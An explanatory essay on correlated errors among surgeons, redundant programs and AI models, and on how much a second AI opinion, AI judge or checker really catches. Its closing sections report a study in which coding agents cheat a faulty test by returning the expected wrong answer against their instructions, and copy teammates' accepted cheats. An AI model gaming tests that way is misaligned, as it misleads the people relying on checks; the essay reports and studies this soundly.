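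They illustrated this with two coins that land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But the coins land tails together 26 percent of the time instead of 25, although neither affects the other. Tails on the first coin suggests that the 60 percent condition holds, just as one surgeon's mistake suggests that the case is difficult.

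Even a small correlation between errors makes a large difference when programs are very reliable. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. The error correlation is about 0.03. A majority vote among five programs would reduce failures more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently, but this slight variation in difficulty limits the reduction to about 100-fold. To get failures below one in a billion, an engineer would need seventeen programs instead of five.

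Difficulty also limits how much a third opinion can help. Suppose that one scan in five is so unclear that every surgeon might as well toss a coin, and that nobody ever misreads the other four. Each surgeon is wrong 10 percent of the time, as before, and r is 0.44. A second surgeon still catches half of the first one's errors. But the surgeons disagree only on unclear scans, where a third surgeon would also be guessing. If the third surgeon settles the disagreements, the final answer is still wrong 10 percent of the time, the same as with one surgeon, compared with 2.8 percent if the errors were independent.

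Adding experts can even do harm, because if most experts are wrong about certain cases, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict on them. Eckhardt and Lee gave an example in which a system worked best with seven programs and failed more often when more were added.

One encouraging result comes from *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. It finds that these programs are less likely to fail together, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If the cases surgeons get wrong were mostly ones that neurologists find easy, a surgeon and a neurologist would be wrong together less often than if their errors were independent. This is the best argument for choosing a second expert who works differently from the first, though it depends on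 the two having different weaknesses.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the work together. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

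Six of the programs never failed, and all of them were right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 tests if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. Eight programs failed on each of two tests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI and also found far more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

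Knight and Leveson could therefore reject independence with great confidence, but that alone doesn't show how much protection a second program would have given. Their tables imply that a program picked at random failed on about 700 tests in a million, and that two picked at random failed together on about 13. So when the first program failed, the second would also have failed about one time in 54, compared with one in 1,900 if their failures had been independent. The second program would still have been right about 98 percent of the time when the first was wrong. That is excellent for most purposes, but it may not be enough for a missile defence that must fail no more than once in a billion decisions.

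That average also overstates the typical benefit of a second opinion, because one bad program accounted for half of all failures and mostly failed alone. Some other pairs were useless as checks on each other. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 71 tests, and two Californian programs failed on all of those. A buyer who picked these three for their geographical diversity would have had no correct answer in any of the 71 cases.

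Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different wrong answers. Some joint failures may have shown up as differences between the programs' results, so the catch rates for these pairs could be higher than one would estimate from their joint failures.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Some came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true mathematically but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

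Knight and Leveson suggested, as one possible explanation, that testing made the overlap worse. Programmers can often spot and remove a careless slip that only one person would make, but a subtle misunderstanding that many people share is more likely to survive. The same would apply to doctors, so a hospital that trains its staff to avoid obvious blunders will have fewer errors, but those that remain may be the ones a second doctor is least likely to notice.

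Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study was limited because it used one short program and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the programmer with the most experience of this kind of software also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should stop assuming that versions fail independently when they calculate how safe a system is, not that extra versions were worthless.

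### How many independent opinions is a panel worth?

Some experts give numbers instead of answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose several surgeons estimate how many weeks the patient's leg will take to recover, and she averages their estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts with correlated errors is only as informative as a smaller group of independent ones. If there are n equally good experts and every pair has error correlation r, the equivalent number is:

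effective number of opinions = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Experts consulted | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.11 |

The formula holds because averaging tends to cancel the errors particular to each surgeon, but not the ones they share. If a typical estimate is off by six weeks, the average of ten independent estimates is typically off by 1.9 weeks. If the surgeons' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten is typically off by 4.4 weeks, and consulting every surgeon in the country would only reduce that to 4.2.

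Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, described what another correlated expert adds as "usually very little". The second expert still adds more than any later one. At a correlation of 0.5, the second expert adds one-third of an independent opinion and the third adds only one-sixth.

Halasy and Shafrin's model shows how easy it is to overlook this. They simulated patients whose doctors each gave a diagnosis as a random number between 0 and 1, with anything from 0.25 to 0.75 counting as correct. Patients averaged the numbers they heard. One second opinion cut the share of wrong diagnoses from 50.1 to 25.8 percent, and another cut it to 16.0 percent. But the simulation drew every opinion independently. If the second doctor had repeated the first doctor's number half the time, the share would have fallen only to about 37.5 percent. (Averaging is also an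 odd way to combine diagnoses, since a patient can't have half an operation.)

Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If doctors' errors were as correlated as the medical figures, no number of doctors would be worth more than about 1.3 independent ones. But these figures may exaggerate the problem where they are based on experts' opinions rather than their errors. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would always agree without sharing any mistakes.

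The formula is also only a rough guide for yes-or-no questions. In the example of the unclear scans, three surgeons count as 1.6 independent opinions, but their majority verdict was no better than one surgeon's. Predicting how a panel will vote requires knowing how difficulty varies from case to case, as well as the average correlation.

### When careless experts confirm each other

In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's market for laptop repairs, two matching diagnoses were always right because wrong guesses never matched. Suppose instead that two careless technicians name the same wrong fault with probability m. (In the earlier formula for this market, m stood for the share of visitors who were checking.) If a technician does the tests with probability x, and the tests always reveal the fault, then two blind diagnoses that match are right with probability:

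x² / [x² + m(1 − x)²]

In the next table, m is 0.6, perhaps because most lazy technicians blame the battery. The last two columns give the chance that a technician's diagnosis will match a randomly chosen rival's.

| Share of technicians who test | Chance that a match is right | Match if he tests | Match if he guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 99% | 87% | 8% |
| 50% | 63% | 50% | 30% |
| 23% | 13% | 23% | 46% |

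Shared guesses do little harm when most technicians are careful. But in the market where only 23 percent do the tests, a customer should trust a diagnosis less after a second technician confirms it. A single diagnosis there is right 23 percent of the time, but a confirmed one is right only 13 percent of the time, because matching diagnoses come from two careless technicians more often than from two careful ones.

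The technician's incentive to work changes in the same way. When half of his rivals do the tests, testing raises his chance of a match by 20 percentage points, compared with 50 if careless guesses never matched. When only 23 percent do them, testing lowers his chance of a match, so a technician who finds the real fault is more likely to lose the customer than one who blames the battery without opening the case. Testing lowers the chance of a match whenever x, the share of rivals who test, is below m/(1 + m), which is 37.5 percent here.

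These figures are only an illustration, because they hold x fixed. In a full model, customers would notice that matching opinions had become less reliable and change how they shop, and experts would respond to that, so we can't tell from this arithmetic alone where the market would settle. But before anyone adjusts, the more often careless experts give the same answer, the less a customer can reward care by comparing answers.

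### A break-even rule

A second opinion is worth its cost if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the fee and the expected cost of false alarms:

q × catch rate × H > F + (chance of a false alarm) × A

H is the harm the client avoids when the second expert exposes an error and she gets the right treatment. F is everything she spends on the second opinion, including her time. A is the loss from a false alarm, such as extra tests, delay, and the risk that she abandons a correct diagnosis.

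Suppose the sciatica patient would pay €5,000 to avoid a wrong decision about surgery. A false alarm would cost her €1,000, and the second opinion costs €200. Each surgeon is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the second opinion prevents €450 of harm on average and adds €90 in false-alarm costs, so it is worth €360 before the fee. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is worth €180, which is less than the fee. She breaks even at a correlation of 0.44.

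All of this assumes she has some way to settle a disagreement. If she simply follows the second surgeon, A becomes as large as H, and an equally accurate surgeon's opinion is worth nothing, even if it is free.

A disagreement can be useful even if nobody settles it. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. A false alarm delayed a train, while an undetected error might have caused a collision. When the harm from an undetected error (H) is that much larger than the harm from a false alarm (A), a second program can be worth having even if it shares most of the first one's faults.

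The rule also helps patients choose a second expert. Suppose a patient can consult a surgeon who is wrong only 5 percent of the time but trained with the first surgeon and makes only mistakes that the first also makes. He would catch half of the first surgeon's errors and raise no false alarms, which is worth €250. A doctor from another field is wrong 20 percent of the time, but her mistakes are independent of the first surgeon's. She would catch 80 percent of the errors and raise 180 false alarms per 1,000 patients, which is worth €220. If a false alarm cost only €500, she would be the better choice, at €310. Broomell and Budescu similarly report that when opinions are averaged, adding an expert who differs from the others can help more than adding the most accurate one available.

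Patients rarely know q or r. For yes-or-no questions and two equally accurate experts, though, they don't need to know them separately. Half of all disagreements are then caught errors and the other half are false alarms, so the rule becomes:

(share of cases in which the experts disagree) × (H − A) / 2 > F

In the Massachusetts Medicaid programme, second doctors rejected 26 percent of proposed disc operations and 4 percent of proposed gallbladder removals. If half of those rejections were right, and the stakes were the same as for the sciatica patient, a second opinion would have been worth €520 for a disc operation and €80 for a gallbladder removal. Surgeons may disagree so little about gallbladders because they are seldom wrong, or because they make the same mistakes. In the second case, another surgeon's opinion is still poor value at €200, but a new scan or a doctor with different training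 may be worth the money.

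## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A second opinion from an AI model often costs a few cents and arrives within seconds, so search cost hardly matters. The value of a second opinion then depends mainly on whether the second model makes the same mistakes as the first. Researchers can measure this more easily for AI than for doctors, because they can ask hundreds of models thousands of questions with known answers.

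*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the same mistakes. It used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's, called Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the paper calculated wrong-answer agreement, which is how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong.

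When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. One Google model and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99.8 percent of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

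Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70 percent of the models that miss a question choose the same option, and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong options. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong answer 54 percent of the time, not far below Helm's average.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and allows for this when measuring how often two models make the same mistake. Across 38 models and ten tests, pairs of models still made the same mistakes more often than expected, but the excess was only roughly 9 to 17 percent of the largest possible.

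The corrected figure helps researchers decide whether two models are unusually alike, but a client needs the uncorrected one. If both models choose the same wrong option, the second doesn't reveal the first one's mistake, whatever led them to choose it.

### Allowing for accuracy

Two good models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that allows for this:

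CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy as these would give the same answer if their errors were independent and they chose wrong options at random. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has k options:

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time on questions with four options, and they give the same answer 86 percent of the time. The formula predicts 81.3 percent agreement for models this accurate, so their CAPA is only 0.25. Two models that are each right half the time and agree on 50 percent of the questions also have a CAPA of 0.25, because their expected agreement is 33.3 percent.

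For two equally accurate models answering yes-or-no questions, CAPA equals the error correlation r. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. If one model gives "yes" a 51% probability and the other gives it 49%, CAPA counts them as agreeing about half the time instead of never. But it still assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

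### Better models err more alike

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, as measured by CAPA. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubted that difficulty explained the trend.

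Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with their simpler measure. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74 percent. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company added 7 points, sharing a basic architecture added 8, and higher accuracy in both models added about 5.

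*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by having them trade an imaginary share in 64 scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was more similar among more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The study measured similar behaviour rather than error, and seven models are a small sample.

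Better models can leave clients with fewer undetected mistakes even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 30 percent of the time with an error correlation of 0.3, and two strong ones are each wrong 10 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.6. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, both weak models would be wrong on 153, and both strong ones on 64. But a second opinion would expose 147 of the first weak model's errors and only 36 of the first strong model's. As models improve, a second opinion loses value because there are fewer errors to find, and it loses more if the remaining errors overlap.

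### AI judges and the models they resemble

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models, without giving the graders an answer key. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, judged 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model had scored 51 percent.

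Judges generally gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The average correlation between marks and similarity, measured by CAPA, was 0.84. Accuracy explained much of this, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges more. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

Shared mistakes can produce this effect without any favouritism. Kim and colleagues used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for marking the others, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60. If they agree on 55 right answers and 12 wrong ones, the weaker model scores 67 rather than 60. A model better than the judge loses marks, because its right answers count as wrong wherever the judge is wrong. Choosing a judge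 from another company reduces the problem only if that judge makes different mistakes.

Using more judges doesn't remove the overlap either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average error correlation between nine AI judges was 0.39, so by the formula for averages they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, the style of the instructions or the random start of training didn't eliminate the shared errors.

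### When the answer key is wrong

All these figures depend on the answer key. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, researchers will record a shared mistake. Good models give the right answer more often than bad ones, so a faulty key can also make better models' mistakes look more similar.

The next table shows how large this effect can be if questions have four options, models err independently and choose wrong options at random, and the answer key is wrong for 3 percent of questions. In every row, the true wrong-answer agreement is 33 percent and the true error correlation is 0.

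| True accuracy of both models | Apparent wrong-answer agreement | Apparent error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.35 |

For models that are right 70 percent of the time, the faulty key adds only 7 points, so it is unlikely to explain Helm's 60 percent by itself. It could explain a lot for the best models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, on a difficult image-recognition test, 42 to 48 percent of the five most accurate models' apparent errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. However, AI judges did some of the flagging and may share the models' mistakes.

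When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, their agreement can't establish whether they or the key are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question for which all four models chose D but the key lists B. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 of 1,500 questions about images on which every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option and the key listed a different one. It calls these questions candidates for correction because the models also tended to share real errors. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious questions by hand and found good evidence of a wrong key for only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

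Using a human rating as the standard causes a similar problem. In Kim and colleagues' third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. But if the human rater was too harsh on a candidate, every model that rated the candidate fairly appears too generous.

### Forecasts that miss together

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Spiro takes this to mean that the models work almost like a single forecaster.

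This number overstates how much bad judgement the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so an event that nobody could have predicted counts as an error for everyone. If the questions were about coin tosses, and two models' forecasts varied independently around 50 percent, typically by 10 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though their misjudgements were unrelated. Spiro compares the models' correlation with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the comparison is fair only if both figures come from similar questions and use the same definition of error.

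All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias. The models may have learned it from people. Human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT followed a similar pattern across topics, although Spiro could compare only five.

The models are old. They were also asked to forecast events that had already happened, so they may have seen some of the answers in training. Leaving out the questions where this seemed likely raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

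### Current models and open-ended questions

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlation among 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation averaged 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. It was somewhat higher between models from the same family, at 0.53 and 0.40.

Even with these correlations, a second model can catch many of the first one's mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong 15 percent of the time, their error correlation is 0.38, and they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of their shared errors, as on Helm. The second model would then give a different answer on about 72 percent of the questions the first got wrong. That figure would be 95 percent if their errors were independent and they chose among three wrong options at random.

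Multiple-choice tests can make a group of models look safer than it is, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still pick it by luck or elimination. Chen also tested a larger group on graduate-level science questions. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions, at least one of 52 models chose the correct answer. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions, though some questions may also have become ambiguous without their options. All the models also failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems and 5 of 63 programming problems.

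Models can invent the same thing even on open-ended questions, where shared errors should be easier to notice. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined references to nonexistent code in programs written in Rust. Of the invented modules, 55 percent came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of other inventions.

For numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models. Measures less sensitive to a few extreme questions gave 0.60 to 0.69. At a correlation of 0.65, all 15 models together would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. A check of the answer key found possible errors in 5.5 percent of the questions, but removing those questions made little difference, so a faulty key was not the main cause of the correlation.

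Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test software with little human help. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs that passed the initial checks made no mistakes in a million tests. But of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

Many of these programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake in three programming languages. But none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed a test, so a client who compared a faulty program with one of those would have discovered the error. Some other shared failures came from an ambiguous instruction, so the programs were less clearly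 at fault.

Agents that look for mistakes can also overlook the same ones. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 20 software projects for bugs and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. The best search found 20.8 percent of them, and most of the agents' other findings were also real bugs. The agents mostly reported similar types of bug, such as faulty arithmetic, and were less likely than maintainers to identify code that failed to handle some kinds of input. A client who asks a second agent to search may therefore get a list with the same gaps.

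### Choosing a second model

A model from another company is a sensible first choice for a second opinion, but the evidence for it is mixed. Model family made a small difference in Chen's tests and no clear difference for numerical estimates. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of how often models invent facts, two Claude models had a 62 percent overlap in the questions they got wrong, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35 percent. GPT-5's overlap may be lower partly because it made fewer mistakes.

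Some pairs seem to have quite different weaknesses. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks that measured how faithfully models responded, while the errors of a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. But in Spiro's study, Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.74. The two studies used different model versions, tasks and definitions of error, so a client can't assume that a pair that works well for one job will suit another.

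Tieman and Markou offer a way to compare models without an answer key. They compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts, because compressing two texts together saves more space when they follow similar patterns. After allowing for how often each character appeared, they found that the excess of shared mistakes on other tests was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. They found no such difference when they compared the meanings of the answers. The method could help a client draw up a shortlist, but they did not test whether choosing models this way leads to better decisions.

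The most direct approach is to test both models on questions like the client's and count how many of the first model's errors the second catches. This takes a lot of questions, because a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time will make only about 50 errors in 1,000 questions. If the second model catches 35 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 83 percent. The client should also have a person check the questions on which both models contradict the answer key, since mistakes in the key would distort the results most there.

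Changing the model doesn't help if the mistake comes from documents that both models read. Ross and colleagues gave trading models commentary that falsely claimed a share's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told them to use a lower figure. All three models they tested always traded in the right direction with neutral commentary, but only 42 to 68 percent of the time with the false commentary. A client who doubts the source material should give the second model different documents.

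## Does checking one AI with another work in practice?

Two models with different weaknesses should catch many of each other's mistakes, but a client benefits only if she ends up with more right answers. That also depends on how she organises the check. She can ask the same model again, or ask another model without showing it the first answer. She can also show another model the first answer and ask whether it is right, or use a checker that has something the first model lacked, such as a set of tests or written guidelines. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried all four methods, though seldom side by side or at the same cost.

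### Asking again or asking another model

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model, Qwen3-235B, answer each question twelve times, then compared three ways of choosing among the answers. The first took Qwen's most common answer. The second had Qwen score its own answers and took the highest-scoring one. The third followed a panel of Qwen and three models from other developers, each of which solved the problem once without seeing the twelve answers.

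The table gives the percentage of questions that each method got right. The last column gives the percentage on which all four panel members gave the same wrong answer.

| Test | Qwen's most common answer | Answer Qwen scored highest | Panel's choice | Best possible choice | Panel unanimous but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 1.4 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
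| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 4.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 14.3 |

Qwen was poor at judging its own answers. On the 674 olympiad problems, using Qwen's own scores to choose answers solved about 22 fewer problems than taking its most common answer, while using the panel solved about 49 more. These are net figures, so the panel may have corrected more than 49 mistakes and overturned some correct answers.

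In Liu's most striking result, the panel picked a right answer to every problem on one competition test for which Qwen had produced one. But that test had only 30 problems, and the panel beat counting by six. The panel achieved about half the gain of a perfect choice on the olympiad problems, and only about an eighth on the science questions. The science scores are surprisingly low for models this strong, so they deserve less weight.

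Liu found that four different models answering once each did better than a vote among 32 answers from one model, Qwen, so the panel's advantage didn't come from asking more often. The panel would also cost an eighth as much if every model charged the same per answer. It might have done better only because the other models were better than Qwen, so Liu also compared panels of similar accuracy, and concluded that what mattered was whether their members made different mistakes.

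Asking one model the same question repeatedly mainly shows which answer the model tends to give. Suppose it gives the right answer to a hard question 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60 percent. A majority vote among three answers is then right 35 percent of the time, and a vote among eleven only 25 percent. Voting therefore filters out occasional errors, but it makes a wrong answer more likely to win when that is the model's most common answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that, for the openly available models it tested, this effect was enough to explain how often repeated answers agreed on something wrong.

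Comparing different models also has a limit, because a client who accepts every unanimous answer will miss the errors that all the models share. On grade-school maths, about half of the panel's few errors were unanimous, although some of these may be mistakes in the answer key. On MMLU-Pro, all four models gave the same wrong answer to one question in seven. Shared misconceptions or faulty questions seem likelier causes than the one Liu gives, that the multiple-choice format forces wrong answers to coincide. The format can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA offers fewer options and had far fewer unanimous errors.

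### When the majority is wrong

A panel of models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted. Models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

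Voting also gives weak and strong models equal weight. The client can avoid this by relying on the best model, but she needs questions with known answers to identify it. The study concludes that consensus doesn't provide reliability, which will have to come from better models or from giving them access to the sources. That seems right for law, because a model that has never learned a rule can't work it out by thinking harder, and adding fourteen others that haven't learned it either doesn't help.

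When models discuss a question, their agreement can be even weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used the Wason task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Groups of models reached identical answers more often than groups of people did. On a version with the same logic in a different form, the models agreed almost completely, but mostly on a wrong answer.

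The same study also hid the group members' answers from one another on the classic version of the puzzle. Agreement among ordinary chat models collapsed, so they had mostly been following each other. Agreement hardly fell among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they mostly reached the same conclusion alone. The models were standing in for human participants, who often get this puzzle wrong, so the study is better evidence about simulated discussions than about how well models solve puzzles.

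### Showing the checker the first answer

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. The checker saw the problem and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. If it rejected the answer, the solver could try again. The researchers measured the benefit as:

gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

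They preferred this to the checker's accuracy, which can be misleading. If a solver is right 90 percent of the time, a checker that approves every answer is also right 90 percent of the time, even though it catches no errors.

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right. A checker rejects 6 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 74 answers it approves are right. That is 73 percent, a gain of 13 points. A second checker that also rejects 6 right answers but only 8 wrong ones yields a gain of just 3 points.

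Lu and colleagues found that models were worse at checking solvers that resembled them. Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, slightly more when it checked a model from the same family, and most when it checked a model from another family. The more alike two models' written solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker approved. Larger checkers rejected fewer right answers, but they did not consistently catch more wrong ones.

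Training in reasoning made models better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but worse at checking their own. This may be because such models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 wrote things like "let me check" in 96 percent of its answers, while two older families did so in 1 to 2 percent. Any mistake left in an answer would then have already got past one check by the same model. Knight and Leveson suggested something similar about tested programs.

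These results don't settle whether a client should hide the first answer from a different model. Lu and colleagues always showed it. Liu hid it from the panel, but compared the panel with a model that scored its own answers, so both the model and the method differed. Seeing the answer helps on some tasks. A hard Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, whereas to check a fact, the second model needs the same knowledge as the first. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in logic and mathematics than in questions of fact.

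### Giving the checker something new

A simple program can check a completed Sudoku, and the solver's misconceptions don't affect the check. A proof checker does the same for a mathematical proof written in a formal language, though somebody still has to make sure the formal statement is the intended one. Where such a tool exists, it doesn't matter how similar the models are.

Special training is a less effective way to improve a checker. Liu compared the panel with four models trained to grade solutions, mainly in mathematics. The panel matched the best of them on competition maths and beat them all on science, so the training seems to help mostly on the kind of problem it covered.

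Tests catch only the errors they are designed to detect, and a faulty test can be worse than none. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. Its instructions forbade cheating and told it to report any task it could not complete. A client who relied on the test would have rejected every program written honestly and accepted only those written to cheat.

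### When agents see each other's work

Vaid mainly studied how agents behave when they can see how others dealt with such a test. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, some agents worked alone and others could read a record of their teammates' programs. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

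This matters for second opinions because two agents that both cheat to pass the faulty test return the same wrong answer for it. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a client who compared the programs might well take them for independent work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Removing the rejected program from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

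Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment, 82 percent still cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted in the record, compared with 20 percent if it had not.

The effect carried over to new work when the conversation continued. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Starting a fresh session seems to restore most of an agent's independence.

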